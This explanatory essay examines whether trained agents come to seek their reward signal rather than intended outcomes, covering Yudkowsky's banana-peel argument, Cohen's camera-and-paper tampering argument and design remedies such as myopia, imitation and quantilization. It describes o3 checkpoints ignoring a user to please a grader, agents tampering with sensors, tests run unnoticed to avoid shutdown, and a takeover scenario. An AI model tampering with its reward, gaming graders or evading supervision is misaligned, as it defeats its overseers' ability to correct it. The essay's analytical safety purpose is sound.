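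A goal over the reward signal also needs a competent agent to fit every environment. *Physics of RL*, an essay that models how reward-seeking might emerge in training, states that reward-seeking is always fit, but a footnote limits this to cases where the model is sufficiently intelligent, can work out the reward, and isn't penalized for slowness. Suppose the trainers deduct a little reward for every second the agent spends thinking. An agent that works out afresh what the person wants will lose more reward than one that goes straight for the apricot. A clever agent with the reward-signal goal would notice this and make a habit of fetching apricots unless something looked unusual. But checking for anything unusual also takes time and gains nothing in a room where nothing unusual ever happens, so a small disadvantage may remain however clever the agent is.

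To seek reward, an agent also needs some concept of it. In its first training, the apricot agent knows about its arm and the fruit, but it can't aim at a register it doesn't know exists. A model can still collect full reward without this concept. In the extreme case that *Physics of RL* describes, it memorises a good action for every training environment. Such a model isn't a reward-seeker, but it isn't a counterexample either, because whether a goal fits depends on what would happen *if* an agent had it.

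Some large language models now meet this condition. Ngo expected models to learn about their own training because the knowledge helps them score well, and Højmark and colleagues found that some already reason about their graders. They studied checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints mentioned what a grader would want in 30–32% of transcripts, and their final actions aimed at satisfying the grader in 39–42%. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model decided to ignore the user. Such tests don't measure how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but they do show that the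 models have a concept of the grader and can act on it.

The argument also requires that the reward depend only on what the agent does. Suppose the trainers had a scanner that could read the agent's goal from its network, and they set the reward to 0 whenever it found a reward-signal goal. No action would then earn an agent with that goal the reward available to an agent with the outcome goal, and step 3 would fail. But trainers with a reliable scanner would already know which goal their agent had, and an unreliable scanner would be another instrument on which the agent needed to produce the right reading.

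Two goals that fit the training data equally well aren't necessarily equally likely to be learned. A learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well, and this bias might favour the goal of getting apricots.

### The banana peel

The two goals fit the training data equally well wherever the reward is correct. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that ideas about later links in the chain from outcome to reward signal should explain the data *better* than ideas about the outcome, if the AI is smart enough to understand those links.

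In his example, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam, and a second person presses a button when they see a strawberry there. Each press labels the object as an instance of what the AI should aim for. One day the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Facts about strawberries or strawberry farms don't explain this label, and neither does the person's idea of a strawberry, because the person never mistook the scarf for one. To predict the labels as well as possible, the AI has to take into account that presses are more likely when a banana peel is on the control room floor.

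The reasoning generalises because causation runs in one direction, from real strawberries to button presses. A good model of "whatever gets the button pressed" therefore already includes real strawberries, along with convincing fakes, slips and anything else that can push the button. A concept of strawberries does not include these later events. Yudkowsky concludes that for a sufficiently intelligent AI, the best model of the labels will always be about what presses the button.

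This also suggests that the problem would begin only once the AI understands the person well enough. An AI that understands fruit but not people can't form the later concept, so it may learn about strawberries as intended and pass every test. The rival explanation could become available long after the designers stopped worrying.

One could try to forbid the later concepts by requiring the AI to find a simple relation between the object and the label that doesn't go through the person or the button. Yudkowsky thinks this might work at first with current methods, but he expects the forbidden content to return. The AI could keep adding details of shape and gloss to its concept of a strawberry until the concept amounted to "an object with the properties that make this person see a strawberry", which would include a plastic one. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. For example, the learning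 method might cap how complicated the strawberry concept can become, or force everything about the person into a separate part of the AI's model.

### What two slips are worth

A small calculation shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose the apricot agent has seen 100 labels and 2 of them are wrong. The outcome hypothesis is that the label shows whether an apricot is on the plate, with a 2% chance of error each time. The probability that it gives to this exact series of labels, called its likelihood, is

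$$0.02^{2}\times 0.98^{98}\approx 0.000055.$$

Consider a downstream hypothesis on which the person also gets the label wrong whenever there is a banana peel on the floor. If a peel was there for both errors and at no other time, this hypothesis predicts every label and has a likelihood of 1, about 18,000 times that of the outcome hypothesis. For the two to be equally probable after the agent sees the labels, the outcome hypothesis would need to have been about 18,000 times more probable beforehand. That is an advantage of about 14 bits, where each bit is a factor of two.

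A learner that strongly prefers simple explanations might well penalize a model of people, floors and fruit peel by more than fourteen bits. But the penalty applies only once, while the benefit grows with the amount of data. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the outcome hypothesis is about 1,400 bits behind.

The errors need to have a pattern. A learner could also account for them by listing them, as in "the label shows whether there is an apricot, except for numbers 37 and 81." There are 4,950 ways to pick two labels out of 100, so identifying the two wrong ones takes about 12 of the 14 bits, and the list doesn't help predict the next label. If the person's finger slips for no reason that the agent could detect, the downstream hypothesis also has to allow for random error and loses its advantage. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for people's systematic mistakes, such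 as always falling for a certain kind of fake.

"The reward equals the number in the register" is true of every label, but it doesn't predict any of them because it doesn't specify what the number will be. To predict the labels, the agent also needs a model of what sets the register, which includes the fact that both apricots and banana peels lead the person to press. All 14 bits come from the part of that model about banana peels, so none of this success is due to the register itself.

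An agent could know about the peels and still want apricots, just as people who know that a thermometer reads two degrees high don't start to want high readings. The calculation compares explanations of the labels, and it bears directly on the agent's goal only if the agent adopts the best explanation as its goal. Yudkowsky's example meets this condition, because the AI learns a concept from the labels and then tries to bring about instances of it. In the simpler kind of training, where updates strengthen whatever earned reward, a better explanation matters only if it helps the agent earn more reward.

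Random labeling errors don't meet that test. If 2% of labels are wrong whatever the agent does, delivering an apricot earns 0.98 on average and leaving the plate empty earns 0.02. No agent can do better than to deliver the apricot, so the outcome goal still fits, even though it leaves some labels unexplained. But if the agent itself can drop a banana peel on the floor, then on a day with no apricot in reach, dropping the peel earns a reward that an agent with the outcome goal wouldn't try to get.

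The likelihoods also tie if no labels are wrong. An outcome hypothesis that allows no errors predicts every label, and so does the hypothesis that an apricot makes the person press the button, which sets the register. Whichever hypothesis the learner found more probable beforehand therefore remains more probable, unless the agent can arrange a case in which the two predict different rewards and observe which reward it gets.

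## What happens when the agent can test what its reward depends on?

An agent that sees its rewards as it works can test whether they depend on real fruit, without waiting for an accident to reveal the answer. It can put a plastic apricot on the plate and see what reward it gets.

This matters most for agents that plan, which learn to predict how much reward each course of action will bring and then take the one with the highest predicted total. Everitt and colleagues describe the standard reinforcement learning agent this way. It calculates the expected sum of future rewards for every possible policy and adopts the policy with the largest sum. The designers have built the pursuit of reward into such an agent, so that pursuit doesn't have to emerge from training, but the agent still has to learn where its reward comes from.

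### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind has reason to interfere with its own reward. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. Nobody could build such a box, but assuming it exists removes the difficulty of measuring what people want, so any remaining failure must have another cause. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

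Michael Cohen explained in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that the agent can account for its past rewards in two ways. On the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. Cohen took the names from the philosophical problem about the frog and the fly. An agent that believes the distal model can raise its reward only by improving the world, whereas one that believes the proximal model needs only to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

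The two models predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. To test them, the agent writes a 1 on a piece of paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1, which is the reward the agent receives.

This experiment could not have refuted the proximal model in favour of the distal one. That would require the number on the box to reach the agent by a route that bypasses the camera, and there is no such route. The agent can change what the camera sees without touching the box, but a change in the box affects the reward only through the camera.

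A cautious agent might suspect a reading error. Suppose it gives the proximal model a 10% chance beforehand, and thinks that under the distal model there is a 1% chance of the program reporting 1 by mistake. After one test, the probability of the proximal model is

$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.01}\approx 0.92,$$

and after a second test with the same result it is about 0.999.

The agent could also refute the camera model by changing the number on the wire that runs from the camera to its computer. It would find that its reward follows the wire, but the wire is even further from the box than the camera is. Each experiment of this sort rules out the earlier of two links, and the process stops at the register because no later link could have a different value.

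Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a high reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may decide that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The paper test shows the agent what its reward depends on but not what the designers intended, since designers who wanted a better world would also have pointed a camera at the box. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives has no reason to distinguish the two, and several of the designs below try to give it one.

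### When a test is worth its cost

Experiments take time and effort that the agent could spend on earning reward in the ordinary way. Suppose that 1,000 steps remain and the box shows 0.6 throughout. If the proximal model is true, the agent can leave the paper in place and get 1 at every step, a gain of 0.4 per step. Suppose also that the agent gives the proximal model a 10% chance and that a test costs 1 unit of reward in total. The expected gain from testing is

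$$0.1\times 1000\times 0.4 = 40,$$

which is 40 times the cost. If the distal model turns out to be right, the agent takes the paper down and has lost only 1.

Now suppose the agent gives the proximal model a chance of one in a billion. The expected gain is

$$10^{-9}\times 1000\times 0.4 = 0.0000004,$$

and the test costs 2.5 million times as much as it is worth. The agent should carry on as if the distal model were certain. With these numbers, a test breaks even at a credence of 1 in 400.

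The number of remaining steps matters just as much. An agent that gives the proximal model a 10% chance but cares only about the next five rewards expects to gain 0.2 in reward from a test that requires giving up 1, so it shouldn't run the test.

The risk of being caught can reduce the agent's expected reward by far more than the paper does. People who see the agent covering its camera may switch it off, and it would then lose all the reward it could still have earned. Without a test, it expects a reward of 600 over the remaining 1,000 steps. With a test and no interference, it expects 640, minus 1 for the test. If a shutdown would leave it with nothing, testing stops being worthwhile once the chance of one exceeds about 6%. Supervision can therefore deter a test, but only if the agent can't find a way to run one unnoticed.

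### The six assumptions

Cohen's argument depends on six assumptions, any of which could be false. He defends them at length in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend the first few rounds working out what earns points. (He gives the same example to people who doubt that trained agents pursue reward at all.) The assumption fails for narrow tasks that an agent can do well by fixed habits.
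2. The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly. Cohen expects this of advanced agents by default, but it fails for some unusual designs, including one of his own.
3. The agent doesn't start with an overwhelming bias against the proximal model. This fails when the proximal model is much more complicated to describe than the distal one, as it is in chess.
4. The agent can test the two models cheaply. This fails if the agent cares only about the near future, if it has stopped seeing its reward, or if none of its available actions could separate the two models.
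5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it. The achievement that concerns Cohen is gaining enough power to secure the reward permanently. The assumption fails if people confine the agent so tightly that they can show this to be impossible.
6. An advanced agent will usually beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win. Here the opponents are the people who want to stop it. The assumption fails for agents that are no more capable than people, and Cohen makes no claim that those are dangerous on their own.

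The first four assumptions are enough to conclude that the agent would run the test and adopt the proximal model. The last two concern how much damage follows. Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that the agent would never finish protecting its camera, because it could always spend more energy guarding against asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. An agent that had reduced the chance of losing its reward to one in a million would still prefer one in ten million. Cohen concludes that the agent would compete with people for all usable energy and that people wouldn't survive.

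Other advanced AIs might help people resist, but Cohen thinks they would have the same weakness. If they also want to control their own rewards, the first agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. This argument applies only to AIs that also satisfy the first four assumptions, and not, for example, to AIs that only imitate people.

Most of the argument about what the agent will aim at depends on the bias against the proximal model, and chess shows how large this bias can be. Suppose an agent has only ever seen chess boards and can only move pieces. The distal model is short, since it only has to describe a chess board and a rule that winning brings reward. The proximal model has to describe a planet with a computer on it, a simulated game inside the computer, and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen expects the agent to find this so improbable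 that a test would never be worthwhile. Even if the agent considered the proximal model, it would struggle to design an experiment using only chess moves.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses chess to illustrate the opposite outcome. Its agent gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and once it is intelligent enough, it modifies its sensors to report the maximum reward. The two examples don't conflict, because this agent knows that it has sensors and can alter them. The outcome depends on how much the agent already has to understand about the world outside the game.

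An agent that does useful work in offices or laboratories needs to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model requires little extra description. Cohen also expects developers to build many advanced agents from pre-trained models of the world. Large language models fit this description, since they learn about cameras and computers from ordinary text before any reward training.

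Designers could deliberately try to bias an agent against the proximal model, for instance by marking some rewards as invalid so that the model becomes harder to state. Cohen thinks such approaches deserve study, but he doubts that a strong bias will arise by accident, because an agent that dismissed this reasonable hypothesis would probably dismiss many others and be less competent as a result. This is the weakest step in his defence, since an agent could be closed-minded only about how its own reward is produced and lose nothing, as long as it never had a chance to exploit that process.

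Cohen also estimated how likely his assumptions are to fail. He gave a 25% chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35% of extremely advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid his argument, and a 10% chance that each of those agents violates at least one of the six assumptions. Both figures are one researcher's judgment, and he deliberately made them generous to optimists.

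### Reward as evidence of what people value

The paper test doesn't show what the designers intended, so one remedy is to build an agent that aims to fulfill their intentions and uses reward only as evidence of them. Everitt and Hutter studied such an agent and found that this change alone makes no difference.

In their example, a chess agent can bring about a neutral position or a loss, and it can also rig its sensor. It considers two accounts of what its designers value:

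| Account | Agent's credence | Value of a neutral position | Value of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report 1, only the second account predicts the reward it receives. The agent therefore becomes certain that losing is good and values the outcome at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 on either account, so the agent chooses to lose and creates the evidence that losing was right. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unrestricted agent of this kind assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

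Their remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. In every state that an action might lead to, the agent must expect each possible reward with the same probability that its beliefs about the designers' values would give. A rigged sensor makes a reward of 1 certain, whereas the agent's beliefs about values give it a probability of only 1/3 after a loss, so the agent may not rig the sensor. The loss is then worth

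$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1=-\tfrac{1}{3},$$

and the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards that it sees. The restriction only stops it from choosing an action because of what the evidence will make it believe. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: seeing milk there should change your mind about whether you have milk, but deciding to look should not.

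They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, seven levels of reward and ten candidate accounts of value. The ordinary agent always chose a state in which a faulty sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors.

This requires extra work from the designers, who must supply a list of possible values and starting probabilities that agree with the agent's predictions wherever the sensors are sound. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating these probabilities from a few states that the designers know to be sound, and two such states were enough in the simulation. Their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

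The list of possible values creates a deeper difficulty. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that self-deception may be directly valuable under some accounts of value. If "a high sensor reading is good in itself" is on the list, honest rewards will support it as strongly as they support the intended account. The designers therefore have to leave it out or give it a low starting probability, which means supplying the distinction themselves because the rewards can't teach it.

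### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues describe another approach, in which the agent predicts the future each plan would lead to and scores that future with its current reward function. Suppose the apricot agent's reward function is a program that counts apricots. If the agent considers rewriting the program so that it always outputs a million, the current program counts no apricots in the predicted future and gives the plan a score of 0.

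They illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward maximiser changes it so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects them all.

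Agents that judge plans by their present reward function have no reason to step on the tiles. There are two versions of such agents. One accounts for the fact that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user to keep collecting rocks. The other plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions, so it neither avoids the user nor changes the function. This second version accepts correction but doesn't prepare for it, so an agent that cares only about rocks today may block its own way to the diamonds it will pursue tomorrow. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

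This method protects the reward function, but not the information that goes into it. If the program counts apricots in a camera's picture, the current program will score a photograph of an apricot as highly as a real one. To show this problem, Everitt and colleagues built a second grid in which the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own lens. Their solution is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world, because an agent that has just taped up a picture doesn't believe it has found a diamond. However, the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, and in a neural network they may be just a long list of numbers.

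In *AI X-risk >35%*, Cohen objects that this answer works only if the designers can give the agent a perfect model of the world, which they can't do outside simple games. This slightly overstates the requirement, because Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its own model. But someone still has to write a program that recognises "there is an apricot on the plate" in whatever form the agent's beliefs take. Writing that program is about as hard as the original problem, although the agent has no reason to tamper with it.

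### Agents that don't run the test

Cohen's argument also fails if the agent never compares the two models. The simplest way to prevent the comparison is to stop showing the agent rewards. If it knows it will see no more rewards, it has nothing to gain from holding up the paper. It can still try to maximise the reward it would have received, but it remains unsure which model describes that reward.

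An agent with 90% confidence in the distal model would then maximise 0.9 times the number on the box plus 0.1 times the number the camera records. Cohen points out that a very capable agent could nearly maximise both. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting it and to making the world better. Neither number can exceed 1, so neither aim can overwhelm the other. He considers this approach promising, but it prevents the agent from learning anything more about its goal from new rewards, which many developers would be reluctant to accept.

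One design that Everitt and colleagues discuss has a similar effect. The agent works out which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and pursues that function. Cohen, discussing an earlier version that used rewards directly, notes that the safe policy would never put paper in front of the camera. The agent therefore never gets evidence against the distal model.

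Myopic agents care only about the next few rewards. The agent that looked five steps ahead had no reason to give up 1 unit of reward for a test worth 0.2, and it would have even less reason to start a long effort to protect its camera. But a myopic agent can't plan for the long term, which is often why designers wanted an agent. The time limit also has to be secure. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent that maximises its reward until a timer goes off might break the timer. So if the timer runs for an hour, designers need to ask whether the agent could break it in that time, as well as whether it could seize power.

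Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already argued that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to gain power over their own reward. Their response is to make the agent myopic and confine it. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent, which can only display text, and the episode ends before the operator leaves. The agent cares only about rewards in the current episode, though it can learn from all earlier ones. It might still manipulate the operator into giving high rewards, but it has no reason to persuade them to do anything outside the room. People outside receive only what the operator has understood and can pass on.

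Risk-averse agents can look far ahead and still avoid the test. Cohen's risk-averse agent considers many models that fit its past observations and judges each plan by the worst outcome any of them predicts. In the earlier example, ordinary work earns 600 on both models. A test followed by the best response earns nearly 1,000 if the proximal model is true, but 599 if the distal model is true. The worst case is 599 with a test and 600 without one, so the agent doesn't test, even if it thinks the proximal model is very likely.

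The same caution makes the agent reject unfamiliar plans that would have turned out well. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place, and over time it learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor does. Cohen expects it to earn more than the mentor, but how much more depends on how pessimistic the designers make it. If they leave too few models in the set, the distal model may drop out, which would remove the agent's reason for caution.

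### Agents that copy people

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that. It has no reward to test or protect. Cohen regards this as the safest option and said on the Hear This Idea podcast that he would be happiest if developers used nothing else. He argues that no human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious error. He acknowledges that some safety researchers disagree. The main drawback is that even a perfect imitator performs no better than the people it copies.

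Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization as a compromise. The agent still picks from the things a person might do, but only from those that would earn unusually high reward, such as the top 20%, or the top trillionth for a much more ambitious agent. If its model of human behaviour were exact, it would only do things that some human would do.

Cohen worries that the model of human behaviour won't be exact. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible model may give a bizarre action a probability of one in a million because the action can't be ruled out. This is a million times larger than the trillionth from which the ambitious agent picks. Bizarre actions that earn very high reward can therefore make up that entire trillionth, and the agent then maximises reward almost without restraint. Cohen suggests that the imitator should request more demonstrations when it is uncertain, instead of spreading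 probability over bizarre actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from human behaviour, but the agent infers the goal behind what people do and then pursues it. The same ambiguity returns in another form. People acted to bring about things they value, according to the distal model, or to get records of human actions into the agent's computer, according to the proximal model. The proximal model fits because every action the agent knows about had that effect. An agent that adopted it would seize control of the machine that enters the records. Everitt and Hutter likewise warn that such an agent might distort what it sees, so that people appear to want something easier to provide. However, Cohen thinks the proximal model may look less plausible from the start here than it does for reward.

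### Asking people what they meant

The designers of the magic box could settle the question by saying that they care about the number on the box. In Yudkowsky's strawberry example, the teacher could likewise say that they mean the object that causes the picture. This suggests building agents that notice when their evidence fits more than one goal and then ask people which one they intended, an approach known as ambiguity identification. Asking takes little effort and, unlike the paper test, can produce an answer in favour of the distal model.

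But asking helps only if the agent has been designed to act on what people mean. An ordinary reward maximiser would gain little from the answer, because "We meant the box" is true but doesn't change the reward's dependence on the camera. The agent could believe its designers completely and still hold up the paper. Even if their answer reduced its credence in the proximal model from 10% to 1%, a test that gives up 1 unit of reward would still have an expected gain of 4.

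Cohen told Hear This Idea that he hadn't seen a convincing way to build such an agent, though he didn't claim it was impossible. A planning agent has actions, observations and a procedure for choosing between actions, and it isn't clear where in that procedure an English sentence should go. Language models do follow written instructions, but where developers used reward to train this behaviour, the model's goal could still be either to do what the instruction means or to earn the reward for appearing to do it.

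The agent also has to think of both interpretations before it can ask about them. Yudkowsky's argument about later concepts implies that an agent couldn't do this until it understood cameras. It would need to check again whenever it learned something new about how its reward reaches it.

### Policies shaped by updates alone

Most of these designs are for agents that hold explicit beliefs about their reward and use those beliefs to plan. Developers who train a neural network by reward usually get only a policy, and they can't simply insert a rule about how it should treat its beliefs. The table shows how far each design applies to such a policy.

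| Design | Does it apply to a policy shaped by updates alone? |
|---|---|
| Reward as evidence, with restricted actions | No. It needs explicit probabilities for rewards and values. |
| Judging plans by the present reward function | Not directly. The agent needs a predictive model and a reward function that it can apply to imagined futures. |
| No further rewards | Yes, once developers stop training and stop showing the policy any scores. |
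| Myopia | Partly. Developers can base each update on near-term reward only, but the policy may still learn a longer-term goal. |
| Risk aversion | Partly. Developers can train a policy against pessimistic predictions of what its actions will lead to. |
| Imitation | Yes. Updates can train a policy to predict human actions. |
| Quantilization | Roughly. Developers can penalise a policy for moving away from an imitator. |
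| Inverse reinforcement learning | Only indirectly. The inferred goal can supply the reward, which then passes through a register as usual. |
| Asking people | Only as a learned habit, which lasts as long as training rewards it. |

For risk aversion, Cohen pointed to RAMBO-RL, a method by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. It trains a policy to earn reward while a second network learns to predict the lowest reward consistent with past data. For quantilization, the nearest equivalent is a common way of training language models. The model first learns to imitate human text, and developers then train it with reward while penalising it for straying too far from the imitating model. Cohen sees a possible path to safety if developers keep the penalty strong. But he expects them to weaken it as reinforcement learning improves, because they tend to set its strength by how well the model performs.

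Some of the work on present reward functions may also apply here. SARSA and Q-learning are standard methods for learning the value of actions through repeated updates. Everitt and colleagues report that some forms of SARSA may naturally take later changes to the reward function into account, as the agent that avoided the user did, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

A policy that never sees its reward can't run the paper test and learn from the result within an episode, but training can have a similar effect without the policy forming any hypothesis. Suppose a policy usually does ordinary work, which earns 0.6, but by chance holds up the paper in one episode out of 1,000, which makes the register hold 1. Under the update rule from the apricot example, with the same step size of 0.4, one such episode raises the probability of using the paper from 0.1% to about 0.14%. Ordinary work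 earns only the average, so it doesn't lower that probability. If the policy never tries the paper, the probability of using it doesn't rise.

Cohen expects training on sufficiently varied tasks to produce policies that form and test their own hypotheses. To do this within an episode, a policy needs a visible sign of success, such as a video game score. Its experiments would then reveal what determines the visible score, but that score may be only a copy of the number in the register.

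## Does randomizing the delivery of reward help?

Trainers can't make the register disagree with the reward, but they can change when the reward arrives, what the agent sees of it and which action it applies to. Several different proposals are called randomizing reward. Most remove goals about a number the agent sees but leave goals about the number that trains it. One proposal achieves more by collecting feedback on actions the agent didn't perform. This can stop updates from strengthening interference with the register, but it leaves the goal of pleasing whoever gives the feedback.

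### Holding back rewards at random

Suppose that after each episode a program replaces the reward with 0 with probability $p$, whatever the agent did. Let $R$ be the reward the episode would have earned, and let $W$ be 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The register then holds $WR$, and its average under policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[WR]=\mathbb{E}[W]\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R].$$

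The first step works because the coin flip is independent of the agent's actions. It multiplies every policy's average reward by the same factor, $1-p$, so a policy that earned more than another before still does. With $p=0.3$, an agent that always fetches the apricot averages 0.7 instead of 1, and an agent that leaves the plate empty still gets 0. Every goal that fitted before therefore still fits.

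The updates shrink in the same proportion. Under the update rule from the apricot example, with even odds and a step size of 0.4, an average episode raises the preference for fetching by 0.1. With three rewards in ten held back, the average rise is 0.07. When an agent fetches an apricot and gets 0, the update makes it slightly less inclined to fetch, but this only slows training.

The coin also does little to deter an agent from holding paper in front of its camera. In the earlier example, the coin reduces the expected gain from this test from 40 to 28, but the agent still gives up about 1 to run it, even if it has to repeat the test when the coin hides the result.

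The coin also gives the agent something new to tamper with. An agent with the reward-signal goal that can reach the program flipping the coin can fix the result and earn 1 in every episode. An agent with the outcome goal leaves the program alone and earns 0.7, so the outcome goal no longer fits in that environment.

Trainers could instead skip the update in some episodes. If an agent with the reward-signal goal knew that an episode had no update, it would have no reason to fetch the apricot, so it would behave differently from an agent with the outcome goal. But training can't act on a difference that appears only when there is no update. If the trainers punish the agent for staying idle, they put a reward value in the register, and the episode is no longer one without an update.

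Skipping updates is more useful when the trainers choose which episodes to skip. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, 10 offered only a plastic apricot that fooled the person. If the trainers recognise and skip those 10, agents with either goal earn 990 out of 990. The scores tie only if the trainers catch every plastic apricot.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

Researchers have studied hidden rewards for a practical reason, which is that a robot at work often has nobody around to score it. The standard description of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, assumes that the agent sees a reward after every action. A *monitored* Markov decision process adds a monitor that stands between the reward and the agent:

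$$\hat r_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r_t,\,s^M_t,\,a^M_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $s^M_t$ is the state of the monitor and $a^M_t$ is the agent's action on the monitor. The agent sees $\hat r_t$, which may be a number or a blank. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) treats an ordinary Markov decision process as the special case in which the monitor always shows the true reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes examples in which the agent sees the reward only when it presses a button, carries a special item or enters an area with instruments.

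*Beyond Optimism* (2024) shows how this can make a common way of learning fail. An agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees what coins are worth only after pressing a button that turns monitoring on. An "optimistic" agent assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried, so it values both coins equally and takes the nearer one. Because it doesn't see the coin's reward, it never corrects its estimate. It has to press the button first to find the best policy, even though pressing it gains nothing directly.

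Hidden rewards count in full towards the agent's score, and monitoring can reduce that score. An agent that wanted to *see* high numbers would keep monitoring after it knew which coin was better, even when this lowered its score. The set-up can therefore separate wanting reward from wanting to observe it, but not wanting reward from wanting the outcome, because the best policy is by definition the one that collects the most reward, seen or unseen.

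Some of these problems are "hopeless", such as those in which the agent can never observe any reward. A similar problem arises on a small scale if trainers hide the reward whenever a plastic apricot is on the plate, because the agent gets no evidence about whether plastic counts.

### Showing the agent a false number

Trainers can also show the agent one number and train it on another. Suppose a screen in the apricot room displays a score, but in half the episodes the score is reversed, so it shows 0 for an apricot on the plate and 1 for an empty plate. An agent that wants a high number on the screen, and knows about the reversal, leaves the plate empty in those episodes and earns half the available reward. Training weakens this goal just as the photograph weakened the goal about camera A.

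An agent with the reward-signal goal and an agent with the outcome goal both ignore the screen and earn full reward. As with the log files in *The behavioral selection model*, a goal about the screen does well in training only while the best way to achieve it also raises the reward used for the update. When the display is false, the best way to achieve that goal no longer raises that reward.

A false display would also mislead an agent that held up the paper and watched the screen, but updates would still strengthen the habit of holding up the paper if doing so made the register hold 1. Many language models never see a score, so a false display cannot be used on them.

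### Marking rewards as invalid

A host of Hear This Idea asked Michael Cohen whether trainers could put the paper in front of the camera themselves a few times and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagined a button that the trainers press to mark a reward as wrong. The distal model, on which the reward equals the number on the magic box, doesn't change. The proximal model becomes "the reward equals the number the camera records, as long as the button is not pressed". When someone does press it, this model can predict any reward, because the agent sees none that could contradict it.

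So the mark rules out one version of the proximal model, but a slightly longer version takes its place. Cohen hopes such marks can help because enough complications might make the proximal model so long that an agent that prefers simple explanations would find it too improbable to consider.

We can use the earlier numbers to estimate how much complication that would take. The agent gave the proximal model a 10% chance, and the paper test stopped being worthwhile below 1 in 400. To push the model below that threshold, the complications must make it about 44 times less probable relative to the distal model, which takes about 5.5 bits. If the agent plans for a million steps instead of a thousand, the threshold falls to 1 in 400,000 and the trainers need about 15.4 bits.

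That isn't much, since a few lines of computer code contain far more. But it is hard to make the complications count against the proximal model alone. An agent that works out what the buttons are for can replace a long list of exceptions with the short rule that the reward is whatever the trainers' program computes from the camera and the buttons. After that, each new button adds very little to the length of the model. The rule also describes a later link in the chain than the camera, so the trainers may have taught the agent to look at something closer to the register.

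Yudkowsky's toy problem on Arbital uses a mark in a different way. The agent starts with a narrow range of actions and can obtain its reward $R$ only by producing apricots. The trainers then widen the range several times, each time adding an easier way to obtain $R$ without an apricot. During the first few widenings, they use a supplementary signal $Q$ to tell the agent when it has obtained $R$ by a fake method. Then they switch $Q$ off and widen the range again, hoping that the agent has learned to avoid fake methods in general and won't use the new one.

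Yudkowsky adds conditions to stop the agent from passing too easily. The agent has to use its new abilities to get apricots more effectively, so the trainers can't freeze its learning. It must be able to disturb the link between any sensor and apricots, because otherwise it could pass by pursuing that sensor. At some point it must also become able to interfere with $Q$.

If $Q$ lowers the number used for the update, the marked shortcuts earn nothing, and training weakens the goal "make $R$ high, regardless of $Q$". The goal "make the number that trains me high" remains consistent with training, since an agent pursuing it avoids the shortcuts while $Q$ is on. Now suppose that $Q$ is off, that real apricots are within reach in 90% of episodes, and that the new shortcut always works. An agent that takes the shortcut when no real apricots are within reach averages 1, and an agent that wants apricots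 averages 0.9. Further updates would teach the agent to use the shortcut. If the updates stop when $Q$ is turned off, the last stage tests the agent without training it, and the result depends on what the agent happened to learn from the marked examples.

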